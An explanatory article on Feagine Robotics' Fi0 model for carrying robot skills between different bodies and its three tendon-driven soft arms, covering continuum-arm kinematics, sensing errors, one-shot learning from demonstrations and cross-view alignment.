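# Feagine's Fi0: a robot model built to carry skills between different bodies

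## What Feagine announced and the problem it addresses

On 13 August 2026 Feagine Robotics (擎羽科技), a company in Shenzhen, China, announced Fi0, a model for controlling robots, and three soft robotic arms, A01, A02 and A03. Feagine claims that a robot running Fi0 keeps its knowledge of a task when its body changes, so a skill it has with a short arm carries over to a long one. The arms have no elbows and bend along their length when motors pull the cables, or tendons, that run through them. They differ in length, in the load they can lift and in the number of segments that bend independently. Feagine's press release for the launch, *Doctor Octopus Is Becoming Real* (2026), presents the arms both as products and as a ready-made set of different bodies for developing the model.

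Feagine also claims that Fi0 can perform a task outside its training after a person demonstrates it once, without any change to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Feagine wants one model to combine this ability with the ability to work across different bodies. The two are separate, since a model that can control a dozen different arms could still need retraining for every new task.

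A shorter technical post, Feagine's *Fi0* (2026), covers the same design more tentatively. Feagine says in the release that task knowledge stays "intact" when the body changes, but in the post it says it aims to study how such knowledge might carry over, and hopes to find out whether the model can learn how bodies vary instead of switching among a few known robots. Neither text gives a success rate, and the post's wording is probably the safer guide to how far the work has come. 网易 (NetEase) carried a Chinese launch report, *人形之外，擎羽把“身体”变成具身智能的新变量* (2026), a day before the English release. It follows the release closely, in places sentence for sentence, so it adds some detail but no independent check.

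### The company

Peng Rui founded Feagine in March 2025. A profile in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), *29岁香港博士入局具身智能，一年时间融资四轮*, describes him as a 29-year-old with a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Hong Kong. He joined the drone maker DJI at 21 to work on embedded systems for robots. The profile also credits him with a first-author robotics paper in one of the Nature journals. That description fits *A dexterous and compliant aerial continuum manipulator for cluttered and constrained environments* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which came from the same department and concerns a flexible arm carried by a drone.

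*AeCoM* (Peng, Wang and Lu, 2021), an earlier paper from that line of research, describes a quadrotor with a 3D-printed tendon-driven arm. It addresses two problems with such arms. A load at the tip bends the arm away from its calculated shape, and the tendons can go slack. Feagine's products face the same problems. According to 钛媒体, the company designed its own compact drive module, which combines the motor, the gearing and a mechanism for maintaining tension.

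Feagine received a seed investment from MiraclePlus in July 2025, then raised rounds led by Decent Capital in January 2026 and Oriental Fortune Capital in March. In June, Shunwei Capital and 5Y Capital jointly funded a "Pre-A" round, which 投中网's *擎羽科技完成 Pre-A 轮融资* (2026) counted as the company's third in half a year. Shunwei said it invested because soft arms might be safer and cheaper to deploy than rigid ones, and because they suit the training of robot models. Feagine's team page lists Stanford, Tsinghua, Columbia and Cornell among the places its staff come from, as well as Hong Kong and DJI.

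### Policies, bodies and commands

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, and its instructions, into its next movements. One can write it as

a = π(o, l)

where o stands for the observation (camera images, plus the robot's readings of its own position), l for the instruction in words, and a for the action, a list of numbers that goes to the robot's controller. The robot moves a little, takes new readings, and the policy runs again. Some policies output a short run of actions at each call, which helps when the model sits on a distant computer. Su, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, kept a robot's control loop at 25 steps a second or more in this way, despite a long delay on the connection.

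Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a model trained on images and text, which can already connect the word "bowl" with the look of a bowl, and is then trained to output robot movements. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), for example, trains an existing vision-language model on a large collection of movements from several kinds of robot, mixed with images and text to keep the model from losing its earlier abilities. Feagine calls Fi0 a cross-embodiment model, meaning one model trained to control robots with different bodies, and does not use the term VLA for it. Fi0 takes the usual inputs of a VLA along with some others.

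Robotics researchers call a robot's body its "embodiment", which covers its structure, size, sensors, motors and gripper. Two robots of the same make with different grippers count as two embodiments. A degree of freedom (DoF) is one independent way a robot can move. A hinged door has one. An object floating free in space has six, because it can move along three directions and turn about three axes. An arm therefore needs at least six to put its gripper at any position and angle within reach. Many industrial arms have six or seven, while A01 has two.

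### Why a policy fails on a different robot

Suppose a policy has learned to control a rigid arm with a gripper, and its commands consist of seven numbers: three for how far the tip should move, in metres, three for how far it should turn, in radians, and one for the gripper. The command

(0.01, 0, −0.02, 0, 0, 0.1, 1)

moves the tip 1 cm forward and 2 cm down, turns it by about 6 degrees and closes the gripper. Suppose next that A01 takes two numbers, the angles by which its single segment should bend in two directions at right angles to each other:

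(0.01, 0.3)

The first obstacle is that the rigid arm's command has seven numbers and A01's has two. Dropping the last five does not help, because the remaining two would mean something else. On the rigid arm the 0.01 meant a centimetre of travel, but on A01 it means a bend of 0.01 radian. If an arm of length L bends evenly through an angle θ, its tip shifts sideways by L(1 − cos θ)/θ, which for small angles is roughly Lθ/2. Feagine gives A01's length as 12 cm, so the tip would tilt slightly and move about 0.6 mm, roughly a seventeenth of the distance the rigid arm travels.

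A better conversion would correct the scale, but some commands have no equivalent on A01. With its base fixed and only two angles to set, A01 can move its tip only over a curved surface, and the tip's position on that surface determines its tilt. The rigid arm can move its tip two centimetres straight down without tilting, but A01 cannot do this unless something moves its base. The same command can also have different effects on the same soft arm. 钛媒体 explains that stretch under load and friction in the tendons push the tip away from its calculated position, by an amount that varies with the working conditions.

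Camera placement also matters, because a policy learns which movement should follow which image, and the image depends on where the camera sits. If a fixed camera beside the table shows a cube at the left edge of the picture, the correct response may be to move left. A wrist camera moves and turns with the arm, so the cube's place in the picture gives its position relative to the gripper, and a similar picture may require a movement in some other direction. The arm also hides different parts of the scene from each camera. A policy trained on only one of these views has no basis for handling the other.

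Su and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss technical university EPFL, tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, on Embuddy, a tendon-driven soft arm about a metre tall. Both models had been trained overwhelmingly on rigid arms, and without further training both failed at tasks such as putting an orange on a plate. Embuddy repeatedly got stuck partway through a movement because the models produced motions that suited a rigid arm but exceeded Embuddy's bending limits, which are 80 degrees for the first section and 50 degrees for each of the other two.

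The researchers controlled Embuddy as they would a rigid arm, by specifying the position and angle of its tip, and a separate geometric model converted these into tendon lengths. The commands had the right length and format but specified the wrong movements. The test was small, and the main results compare the soft arm with a rigid one only after additional training, so an unfamiliar room and unfamiliar camera positions may have contributed to the failure. However, the arm stopped at its bending limits, which fairly strongly suggests that its different body was a cause.

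The remedy was fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on a smaller set of new data. Su and colleagues steered the arms through the tasks with a joystick, recorded these demonstrations and trained the models on them. OpenVLA-OFT then did as well on the soft arm as on the rigid one in the two tasks where they compared the arms, with ten trials for each success rate. So the knowledge in a VLA can transfer to a soft arm, but this requires new demonstrations and more training on that arm. Feagine complains that this work has to be repeated for every new robot.

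One way to try to avoid this is to separate planning from hardware, which is how 钛媒体 described Feagine's approach in June, six weeks before the launch. The model would output only the intended operation and the path of the tip, and each robot's own controller would translate that path into signals for its motors. A new robot would then need only a new controller. The trials on Embuddy show the weakness of relying on this alone, because a separate layer also translated the paths there and could not fix one that the arm was unable to follow. In its August post, Feagine gives the model more of this work. It writes that robots need no common geometric space of actions, and that Fi0 receives a description of the body and generates actions to suit it. A bending limit can then affect which movement the model proposes.

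Carrying skills between robot bodies matters more if those bodies remain different. Developers of humanoid robots are in effect betting that one shape will do for most purposes, because people built factories and homes around the human body. If a few standard humanoids take over most of the work, transferring skills between very different bodies becomes a smaller problem. Feagine Robotics argues that the humanoid form requires solving balance, dexterity, safety and energy use together in a single machine, and it cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's remark that a creature which only climbs trees would not evolve a human body. The company expects many specialised bodies to exist alongside humanoids, with a shared model providing the generality. Even if humanoids took over, a milder form of the problem would remain, because their hands, cameras and motors differ from one maker to the next.

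### A cube and a bowl

Feagine illustrates its claim with a simple task, placing a cube in a bowl. The gripper approaches the cube, closes on it and lifts it. The arm then carries the cube over the rim of the bowl, and the gripper opens. Suppose a robot can do this with A01, and its owner then replaces A01 with A03, the longest of the three arms.

Much of the task is the same as before. The cube still has to end up inside the bowl. The steps keep their order, since no arm can carry the cube before gripping it. The contacts that matter are also the same, with a firm hold before the lift and a release only once the cube is over the bowl. Feagine Robotics says a model should be able to reuse all of this without learning it again.

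The arm gets there differently, though. A03 reaches further, so a bowl that was out of range may now be within it. A short arm with one segment can do little but move straight toward the cube, while an arm with three segments can often reach the same point in several shapes and can bend around an obstacle, such as a jug in front of the cube. The commands also contain more numbers. A longer arm moving at speed may knock the bowl in a way that the short one would not.

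The line between the two groups is not always clear, especially for contact. Feagine lists the "contact logic" of grasping and releasing among the things that stay the same, but elsewhere in the same text it lists the way contact is made among the things that change. These can both be true, because the task requires any gripper to hold the cube before lifting it, while the arm determines whether the fingers come down from above or in from the side, and how hard they press. But a demonstration shows both in a single hand movement, and a model has to distinguish them. If a person picks up the cube by its left and right faces, that may be a habit, or it may be necessary because the front face has wet paint.

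The order of the steps can also change. With two arms, one might steady the bowl while the other brings the cube, a step the single-arm version didn't have. If the bowl is beyond A01's reach, a mobile base has to drive closer first. After some changes of body, the robot can't perform the task even though the model may still know how to do it. A01 can lift 200 g, for example, so it can't move a 300 g cube.

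### The parts of Fi0

Fi0 processes the task, the scene and the body separately and combines them when it chooses an action. A language instruction gives the goal. If the task is new, the Skill Encoder turns a person's demonstration into skill tokens, vectors that record what happens to the objects, in what stages, with which contacts and to what end. The Cross-view World Encoder maps images from the robot's cameras, wherever they are placed, to a single description of the scene. The Embodiment Graph provides a structured description of the robot's body, including its current shape and state, which another encoder converts into vectors called Body Tokens. Fi0 uses all of these inputs to generate several candidate actions that the body could carry out. The World Dynamics Model (WDM) predicts how each candidate would affect the scene and the robot over several future time steps. In the last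 step, Multi-Objective Action-World Assessment (MAWA), Fi0 scores these predictions for progress on the task, chance of success, physical risk and the model's own uncertainty, and uses the scores to choose the robot's next action.

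## The three soft arms and how they move

A tendon-driven continuum arm is essentially a springy rod with cables running along it near its edge. When a motor shortens the cable on the left, the left side of the rod becomes shorter than the right, so the rod curves left.

### Bending an arm with cables

The best published guide to how Feagine's arms probably work is a paper the company's founder co-wrote while at the University of Hong Kong. *A Tendon-Driven Continuum Manipulator With Robust Shape Estimation by Multiple IMUs* (Peng, Wang and Lu, 2024) describes a 45 cm arm with three segments. Each segment has a flexible backbone, a series of discs along it, four cables and two motors. Each motor controls two cables on opposite sides, winding one in while letting the other out. One motor bends the segment left or right, the other bends it forward or back, and running both together bends it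 in any direction in between. Each segment therefore has 2 DoF, which fits the 2, 4 and 6 that Feagine gives for arms of one, two and three segments.

The amount of cable follows from the geometry of circles. Suppose a segment of length L bends evenly through an angle θ, measured in radians. Its centreline then lies on a circle of radius L/θ. A cable on the inside of the bend, at a distance r from the centreline, lies on a smaller circle of radius L/θ − r and covers the same angle, so its length is

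(L/θ − r) · θ = L − rθ

The motor must wind in rθ of cable, and the opposite cable must lengthen by the same amount. If r is 2 cm (an assumption, for illustration), a 90-degree bend takes about 3.1 cm of cable. The length of the segment does not come into it, so the same pull bends a short segment and a long one through the same angle, but the long one's tip travels further. For a bend in any direction φ, Peng and colleagues give the length of cable number n as

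lₙ = L − rθ cos(φ + (n − 1) · 90°)

This also works in reverse. The motors record how much cable they have wound in, and the lengths of two neighbouring cables are enough to calculate both θ and φ, but only if the segment bends evenly.

### Why the arm yields on contact

The cables hold the arm's shape less firmly than gears hold the angle of a rigid joint. If something pushes on the arm while the motors hold still, the backbone bends until its elastic force balances the push. A rigid arm gives way very little, so the contact force rises steeply as soon as the arm touches something. *A Lightweight Modular Continuum Manipulator with IMU-based Force Estimation* (Zhang, Zhao and Wang, 2022) gives this difference as a reason to put a continuum arm on a drone, which a sudden contact force could knock off balance.

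A rough calculation shows how much softness helps. Let a mass m moving at speed v hit a fixed surface, with a springy body of stiffness k between them. At the moment of greatest force F, the energy of motion has all gone into the spring, so ½mv² = F²/(2k), which gives

F = v√(mk)

Reducing a body's stiffness to a hundredth cuts the peak impact force to a tenth. Reducing the moving mass lowers the force further, and a tendon-driven arm can be light because its motors can sit at the base.

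Some contact with a soft arm can still be unsafe, however. Feagine lists A03's payload as 600 g and its top speed as 1.17 m/s. At that speed the payload alone carries about 0.4 joules, as much as it would gain by falling 7 cm. That is modest, but a screwdriver in the gripper could still injure someone, because the arm's softness doesn't make the tool less sharp.

### The specifications

Feagine Robotics scales the family mainly by adding segments.

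| | A01 | A02 | A03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| DoF | 2 | 4 | 6+1 |
| Length | 12 cm | 30 cm | 50 cm |
| Payload | 200 g | 400 g | 600 g |
| Top speed | – | 0.78 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| Weight | 750 g | – | – |
| Programming | ROS 1, ROS 2, Python, C++ | ROS 1, ROS 2, Python, C++ | ROS 1, ROS 2, Python, C++ |
| Other software | – | Graphical interface, MuJoCo, SAPIEN | Graphical interface, MuJoCo, SAPIEN |

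A dash marks an item that Feagine did not list in its launch release. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is open-source software that lets a robot's parts exchange messages. MuJoCo and SAPIEN are physics simulators where developers can test a movement before running it on the real arm. The payload rises by exactly 200 g with each segment, and the two top speeds have the same 2 to 3 ratio as the numbers of segments. Figures this regular look more like design ratings than separate measurements.

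Feagine sells A01 for moving bases and other platforms that can't carry much. It connects by USB, and a user can guide it by hand. Feagine describes A02 as a desktop arm for teaching, laboratory development and visual servoing (steering an arm using camera images). For A03, Feagine emphasises complex trajectories and data collection for robot models.

Feagine does not explain the "+1" in A03's DoF. Three segments with two directions each account for the six, and the extra one is most likely the opening and closing of a gripper. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* has a similar entry, "6 + gripper", and Feagine advertises force-controlled grippers on an earlier web page, *Light in Build, Mighty in Action*. But Feagine's example of the cube and the bowl requires A01 to grip a cube, and A01's DoF is listed as "2", not "2+1". Perhaps only A03 comes with a gripper as standard, or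 perhaps the extra DoF is something else, such as a rotating base. Unlike a gripper, a rotating base would give the arm more ways to reach a point.

### Where the tip goes

Engineers usually calculate the position of such an arm with the constant-curvature model, which treats each segment as a perfect arc of a circle. Let a segment start at the origin and point straight up, along z, and let it bend towards x. At a distance s along the segment, the arm has turned through θs/L. A short piece ds at that point therefore moves the arm sideways by sin(θs/L) ds and upwards by cos(θs/L) ds. Adding up all the pieces from s = 0 to s = L gives the position of the tip:

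x = (L/θ)(1 − cos θ)

z = (L/θ) sin θ

The tip points at an angle θ from the vertical. As θ approaches zero, x approaches zero and z approaches L, which corresponds to a straight arm. If the segment bends in another direction φ, the arc rotates around the vertical axis and the tip lies at (x cos φ, x sin φ, z).

For A01, L is 12 cm. At a bend of 90 degrees (1.571 radians), L/θ is 7.6 cm, so the tip is 7.6 cm out and 7.6 cm up and points sideways. At 45 degrees, the tip is 4.5 cm out and 10.8 cm up and points halfway between upwards and sideways. The tip cannot reach a point 4.5 cm out and 7.6 cm up, because A01's two angles confine it to a curved surface that does not include that point.

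### What a second segment adds

The upper segment of A02 starts where the lower one ends and in the direction in which the lower one points. For bends in a single plane, the sums from the previous calculation continue from there:

x = (L₁/θ₁)(1 − cos θ₁) + (L₂/θ₂)(cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂))

z = (L₁/θ₁) sin θ₁ + (L₂/θ₂)(sin(θ₁ + θ₂) − sin θ₁)

Feagine gives only the total length of 30 cm, so this example assumes two equal segments of 15 cm. If the lower segment bends 90 degrees and the upper one bends 90 degrees the opposite way, the arm forms an S. The lower segment ends 9.5 cm out and 9.5 cm up, pointing sideways. The upper segment curves back to vertical, adding another 9.5 cm in each direction. The tip ends up about 19.1 cm out and 19.1 cm up, pointing straight up again.

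If both segments bend by 45 degrees in the same direction, they form a single 30 cm arc with a bend of 90 degrees. The formula for one segment gives 30/1.571, which puts the tip at the same point as before, 19.1 cm out and 19.1 cm up, but now pointing sideways. A single 30 cm segment could reach that point only with its tip pointing sideways.

The second segment therefore gives a limited choice of tip direction at a given position. The arm has four numbers to set, and placing the tip at a given point uses up three, leaving one. By bending out of the plane, the arm can move gradually from the sideways approach to the upright one while its tip stays in place, but the tip can only turn through a fixed sequence of directions. A cube in an awkward corner may need a direction outside that sequence.

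Real arms also have bending limits. The segments of the Hong Kong arm bent to 82.5, 88.5 and 90.5 degrees when Peng and colleagues ran the motors at full torque. An arm with the limits of the Hong Kong arm's lowest segment could not quite form the S in the example.

### What a third segment adds

Three segments provide six adjustable numbers, the same number needed to specify a gripper's full position and angle. If a task fixes all six, the arm usually has no spare freedom and can take at most a few separate shapes. Many tasks fix fewer. To pick up a ball from above, the gripper has to be in the right place and point downwards, but it can turn freely about its own axis, so the task fixes five numbers and leaves one free. Touching a button from any direction fixes three and leaves three free. Roboticists call this spare freedom redundancy, and the amount depends on the task as well as the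 arm.

An arm of A03's length, if divided into three equal segments of 16.7 cm, can bend around an obstacle without moving its tip. If the lowest segment bends 45 degrees to the right, the middle one 90 degrees to the left and the top one 45 degrees to the right, the sideways movements cancel out. The tip then points straight up, 45 cm directly above the base, while the arm bulges about 9.3 cm to the right in between. Rotating all three bends around the vertical axis by the same amount moves the bulge to the left, front or back without moving the tip, so the arm can avoid a jug on its right by bulging to the left. A two-segment arm cannot do this, because within ordinary bending limits it has to be completely straight to hold its tip on that line and point upwards.

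Redundancy adds computation. The formulas above give the tip position from the bend angles, but finding six bend angles that produce a desired tip position generally requires a numerical search. The search also needs a rule for choosing among the many shapes that reach that position. Peng lists a paper under review on constant-curvature kinematics by numerical optimisation.

### Where the arc model goes wrong

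All these calculations assume that every segment forms a perfect arc and that the cables pass on exactly what the motors do. A load upsets both assumptions. The weight of an object at the tip turns the arm about its base with a moment equal to the weight times the horizontal distance. With the arm held straight out and the full payload at its tip, and leaving aside the weight of the arm itself, the moments are

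A01: 0.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.12 m = 0.24 N·m

A02: 0.4 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.30 m = 1.2 N·m

A03: 0.6 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.50 m = 2.9 N·m

A03's payload is three times A01's, but the moment at its base is about twelve times as large. If one cable 2 cm from the centreline had to balance that moment, its tension would be about 147 newtons, the weight of 15 kg. Placing the cables further out would reduce the tension, but the arm would be thicker and the motors would have to wind in more cable for the same bend.

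The moment also varies along the arm, from greatest at the base to zero at the tip, so the load bends the lower part of a segment more than the upper part and the segment is no longer an arc. The cables stretch as well. Peng and colleagues locked all six motors and hung weights on the tip. The arm sagged, but the cable lengths at the motors stayed the same, and so did the position calculated from them. The calculated position was off by 2.9 cm with 80 g on the tip and by 21 cm, nearly half the length of the arm, with 480 g.

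Friction adds another error, because a cable loses tension as it slides round a bend. By the standard formula for a rope round a post, the tension at the far end is T·e^(−μβ), where T is the tension at the pulled end, β is the total angle the cable has turned through and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.2, 73 per cent of the tension remains after a 90-degree bend, and 53 per cent remains after the two such bends in the earlier S-shape example. In an arm with several segments, the cables to the outermost segment pass through all the others, so they lose the most tension.

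Friction opposes the cable's movement, so it changes direction when the motor reverses. An arm can therefore settle in two different shapes at the same motor position, depending on whether the motor wound the cable in or let it out to get there. Engineers call this hysteresis. Because of it, a controller can't determine the arm's shape from the current motor position alone.

Better control software removes some of the error. *Tendon friction compensation and slack avoidance for trajectory tracking* (2025) compares two controllers on a continuum arm for surgical use. The simpler one had an average error of 0.90 per cent without a load and 4.29 per cent with 50 g. An adaptive version reduced these to 0.42 and 1.47 per cent, though its error still more than tripled under a load of only 50 g. Changing the mechanism is another way to reduce error. *Improving the kinematic accuracy of a collaborative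 continuum robot by using flexure-hinges* attributes the poor accuracy of most continuum arms under heavy payloads mainly to their slender, soft structure, and proposes a different backbone.

Contact is harder to correct for than a known weight, because it can occur anywhere along the arm. If the middle of a segment rests against the rim of a bowl, the parts above and below the rim may curve differently, and one bend angle can't describe both. These arms are at least partly meant for contact, since Feagine recommends them for tasks in which the arm touches and gives way to its surroundings.

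### Finding out what shape the arm is in

A controller can avoid many of these errors if it measures the arm's shape instead of calculating it from the cables. Feagine wants Fi0 to account for the arm's real-time shape, so the quality of that measurement also matters for the model. The launch release does not name the sensors in the A series, but Peng's research gives some idea of what is possible.

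The sensor in his work is the inertial measurement unit, or IMU, a small chip that measures acceleration and rate of turning. Phones use the same kind of chip to detect which way up they are. Peng and colleagues had already used IMUs to correct for loads on AeCoM, the arm they attached to a drone. On the three-segment arm of 2024, they fixed one to the disc at the end of each segment. Software combines the IMU's two kinds of reading to estimate each disc's tilt. The angle between the discs at the two ends of a segment gives its bend θ, and the way the upper disc leans gives the direction φ. The constant-curvature formulas then convert these angles into a tip position, a thousand times a second. Cable stretch and friction no longer affect the estimate, because it isn't calculated from the cables.

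Peng and colleagues used a motion-capture system to record where the tip really was, and compared it with both estimates.

| Test | Error using cable lengths | Error using IMUs |
|---|---|---|
| Bending in one plane | 20–60 mm, at most 110 mm | 5–15 mm, at most 25 mm |
| Six paths in three dimensions | about 60 mm | about 20 mm |
| Arm still, 80 g on the tip | 29 mm | 13 mm |
| Arm still, 480 g on the tip | 210 mm | 28 mm |
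| Arm moving, 200 g on the tip | 40–200 mm | 20–40 mm |

The IMUs make the largest difference under load. Their error still doubles between 80 g and 480 g, probably in part because the method still assumes a perfect arc between neighboring discs. These figures cover only the error in estimating the tip's position, and moving the tip to a chosen place can add more. An uncertainty of 2 cm would probably be fine for releasing a cube over the bowl, but it could easily make a gripper miss a 3 cm cube, so a camera would have to guide the last part of the approach.

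In the same paper's tests, the arm followed commanded tilts of its tip to within 5 degrees over a 90-second movement, and it repeated the movement 20 times without maintenance. Half an hour of running is reasonable for a university prototype, but it is little evidence of how the arm would hold up over years of use. The prototype's top tip speed was 0.79 m/s, well below the 1.17 m/s that Feagine gives for the slightly longer A03.

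An IMU's estimate of direction gradually drifts because it relies on adding up many small readings of the rate of turning, and the small errors add up too. Gravity gives a fixed reference for tilt but none for rotation about the vertical. *Soft Robot Shape Estimation With IMUs Leveraging PCC Kinematics for Drift Filtering* (Stella, Della Santina and Hughes, 2024) uses the constant-curvature model to filter out the drift and reports a test on a large foam arm. A segment that forms an arc can take only certain orientations, so readings outside them must contain an error. The correction should work best when the arm moves freely, because the filter's assumption is wrong when a load or a contact pushes a segment out of its arc.

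More sensors can help with uneven bending. *Controlling Continuum Robot Shape in Enclosed Space with Embedded Sensing* (2026) describes an arm with a layout close to A03's, with three segments and a length of 51.6 cm, though it is only 2 cm thick. It has seven IMUs along its body, compared with three on Peng's arm. The constant-curvature model supplies the motor commands, but the motors do not hold their positions rigidly, so the arm's real shape can differ from the commanded one. The researchers recorded such movements and the arm's true shapes, then used this data to train models that reconstruct the shape from the sensor readings.

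Cameras are an alternative. *Estimating Continuum Robot Shape under External Loading using Spatiotemporal Neural Networks* (2025) combines camera images with cable movements and fits a smooth curve to the result, without requiring each segment to be an arc. The method worked with and without a load, but the researchers tested it on a fairly short robot with simple loads. They also point out that the wire holding the load was visible in the images, so the network may have relied on the wire instead of the bend. Objects can also block a camera's view, which is likely in the cramped places where a continuum arm is most useful.

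### Whether Feagine was first

Feagine Robotics calls A01, A02 and A03 the first family of tendon-driven soft manipulators "delivered in standardized volume production". Companies sold flexible cable-driven robots long before 2026. Intuitive Surgical's Ion, which the US regulator cleared in 2019, uses pull wires to steer a thin catheter through the lungs, and hospitals have installed hundreds of them. OC Robotics, a British company that General Electric bought in 2017, made cable-driven "snake arms" for inspection and repair inside aircraft structures and nuclear plants.

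Neither is quite what Feagine means, because Ion is a medical instrument that doesn't lift loads, and a snake arm consists of many short rigid links that only approximate a smooth curve. The German company Festo presented a soft, trunk-like arm in 2010, but it used air pressure instead of cables. Feagine's claim may well be correct if "manipulator" means a general-purpose arm for handling objects and "family" means several sizes of one design, but it is wrong as a claim about tendon-driven continuum robots in general.

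"Volume" is the least certain part, because the release gives no figure for how many arms Feagine has built or sold. Feagine's *Intelligence begins with a better body* describes a progression from research prototypes to deployable products, on a timeline that starts in 2023, about two years before the company existed. The product pages suggest that most expected buyers are still researchers. Feagine places A02 in an "Edu" range for laboratories and teaching, and recommends A03 as an experimental subject for people who study how multi-segment soft arms behave.

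## Learning a new task from one human demonstration

Fi0 chooses the points that a soft arm's tip should reach, and an accurate controller can then move the tip there. If training has covered the task, Fi0 chooses the points from an instruction and the camera images. For a new task, a person first performs it once by hand while wearing a camera headband, which NetEase calls the Ego headband. According to Feagine Robotics, Fi0 identifies the objects involved, the order of the steps, the important contacts and the end state from this recording.

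The idea goes back at least to 1970, when a robot in MIT's Copy Demo looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy. *See Once, Then Act* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern form of the problem to a study of block stacking, in which a network took one successful demonstration and the robot's current view as input and output the robot's actions.

### From the recording to the robot's action

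The Skill Encoder is a neural network that turns the recording, D, into a set of vectors, z. These are the skill tokens:

z = E(D)

The policy takes them as an extra input, next to the observation o and the instruction l:

a = π_θ(o, l, z)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The formula omits the Body Tokens, another of Fi0's inputs. The encoder needs to run only once. The policy runs many times during the task, with new images but the same tokens, so each time it has to infer how much of the task is already done.

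Fine-tuning puts the new task into θ instead. In its simplest form, training repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where L measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrated ones, ∇L is the direction of change in θ that increases this error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The demonstrations have to include actions for the robot in question, which usually means that someone steers it through the task many times, as the EPFL researchers did with Embuddy.

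*In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that where a system stores information about a task determines how hard that information is to acquire, how long it lasts and how it can be removed. Deleting the skill tokens returns Fi0 to exactly its earlier state. Undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old parameters, and fine-tuning on one task can worsen performance on others. However, a fine-tuned robot retains its new task, while Fi0 needs the tokens again every time. Feagine Robotics says it chose skill tokens because a model running on the robot itself is hard to retrain often in a factory or a home.

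Because π_θ is fixed once training ends, it already determines what the robot would do for every possible z. A demonstration can select one of these behaviours, including a new combination of familiar steps, but it can't add a movement that no value of z would produce.

### Why Fi0 does not copy the hand

A more direct method would be to track the hand in the recording and make the gripper follow the same path. This is a form of retargeting, which means converting a movement recorded on one body into one that another body can perform. Suppose the person lifts the cube 15 cm, carries it 30 cm to the right and lowers it into the bowl. A01 is only 12 cm long, so it can't follow this path unless something moves its base. A03 might reach far enough, but its middle could hit a jug that the person's forearm passed above. And if the cube starts 5 cm further left than in the recording, any gripper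 that follows the recorded path will miss it.

Storing the path relative to the objects solves the last of these problems. Software finds the cube in the new scene and shifts the recorded movement to match. Huang and colleagues call these methods geometric demonstration transfer, and note that they work only if the recorded contact still suits the new setting. A pinch between thumb and forefinger may work for a two-finger gripper but not for a suction cup.

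Feagine treats the hand's path as one way to meet a task's requirements. A drawer has to go from closed to open whether a hand, a two-finger gripper or a soft arm pulls it. Feagine still uses retargeting, which its data page lists as the last step in turning recordings of people into training data for robots. At run time, Fi0 relies on the skill tokens.

### What the tokens for the cube would have to contain

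For the cube and the bowl, the useful content of a demonstration might look like this:

| Part of the task | What the tokens need to contain | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | This cube and this bowl | The tablecloth, a spoon lying nearby |
| Approach | The cube stays where it is until the grip | The hand's route to the cube |
| Grasp | A firm hold comes before the lift | The number of fingers |
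| Carrying | The cube stays in the grip and clears the rim | The exact height and speed |
| Release | The grip opens only over the bowl | The way the fingers open |
| End state | The cube rests inside the bowl | Where the hand goes afterwards |

The real tokens are vectors of numbers without such labels, and several of them may together encode the information about a single contact. The tokens would have to describe places relative to objects, because "above the bowl" still applies after someone moves the bowl, but "42 cm from the left edge of the table" does not.

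The right-hand column involves some risk, because the policy can't recover a detail that the encoder has dropped. Huang and colleagues give the example of an object that the robot should hold by its handle. If the robot holds it somewhere else, it has done the task wrongly even if it puts the object in the right place. With the cube, the number of fingers seems safe to ignore, but the choice of faces may not be.

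A common way to train an encoder like this, without anyone writing such a table, is to pair a video of a person with a recording of a robot doing the same task from a different starting layout. The encoder turns the video into z, the policy uses z to predict the robot's actions, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error. If every task comes with the same vague instruction, the policy can only tell the tasks apart by using z, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps predict the robot's actions. The exact route of the person's hand helps very little, because the robot took a different one.

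### One event, two cameras

The recording comes from a camera on a person's head, but the robot's cameras may be on its wrist, on its base or beside the table. In a simple camera, an object of width w at distance d covers fw/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 600, a 4 cm cube covers 48 pixels from a head camera 50 cm away and 240 pixels from a wrist camera 10 cm away.

The two videos can differ even more in how things move. When a person lifts the cube, the head camera shows it rising in front of a still table. When the robot lifts it, the wrist camera rises with the cube, so the cube stays still in the picture while the table shrinks behind it. A policy that compared the videos pixel by pixel would detect almost no similarity.

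The Cross-view World Encoder has to turn both into similar descriptions. Feagine wants these to cover the objects' states and relative positions, contacts, the stage of the task and what is likely to happen next. Feagine's launch release names predicting one view from another and aligning the vectors that the networks compute from each view as its two training methods.

Feagine has not published the loss, or error measure, that it uses for this. A standard choice for alignment is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Take N moments, each with one image from the human view and one from the robot's view. The loss is

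L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- uᵢ is the vector for the human view of moment i, and vᵢ is the vector for the robot's view of the same moment. Both have length 1.
- uᵢ·vⱼ is the dot product of two such vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- τ, the temperature, is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts.
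- i and j both run from 1 to N, so the sum over j includes the correct match and all the wrong ones.

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match, and training adjusts the encoders to raise it. Researchers usually add the same expression with the two views swapped.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are three moments: the hand is near the cube, the fingers have closed on it, and the cube is in the air. Early in training, the human view of the closed fingers might have similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the robot's three views. The second view, which is the correct match, then gets a probability of 72 per cent and contributes 0.33 to the sum. If training changes the similarities to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent and the contribution falls to about 0.001.

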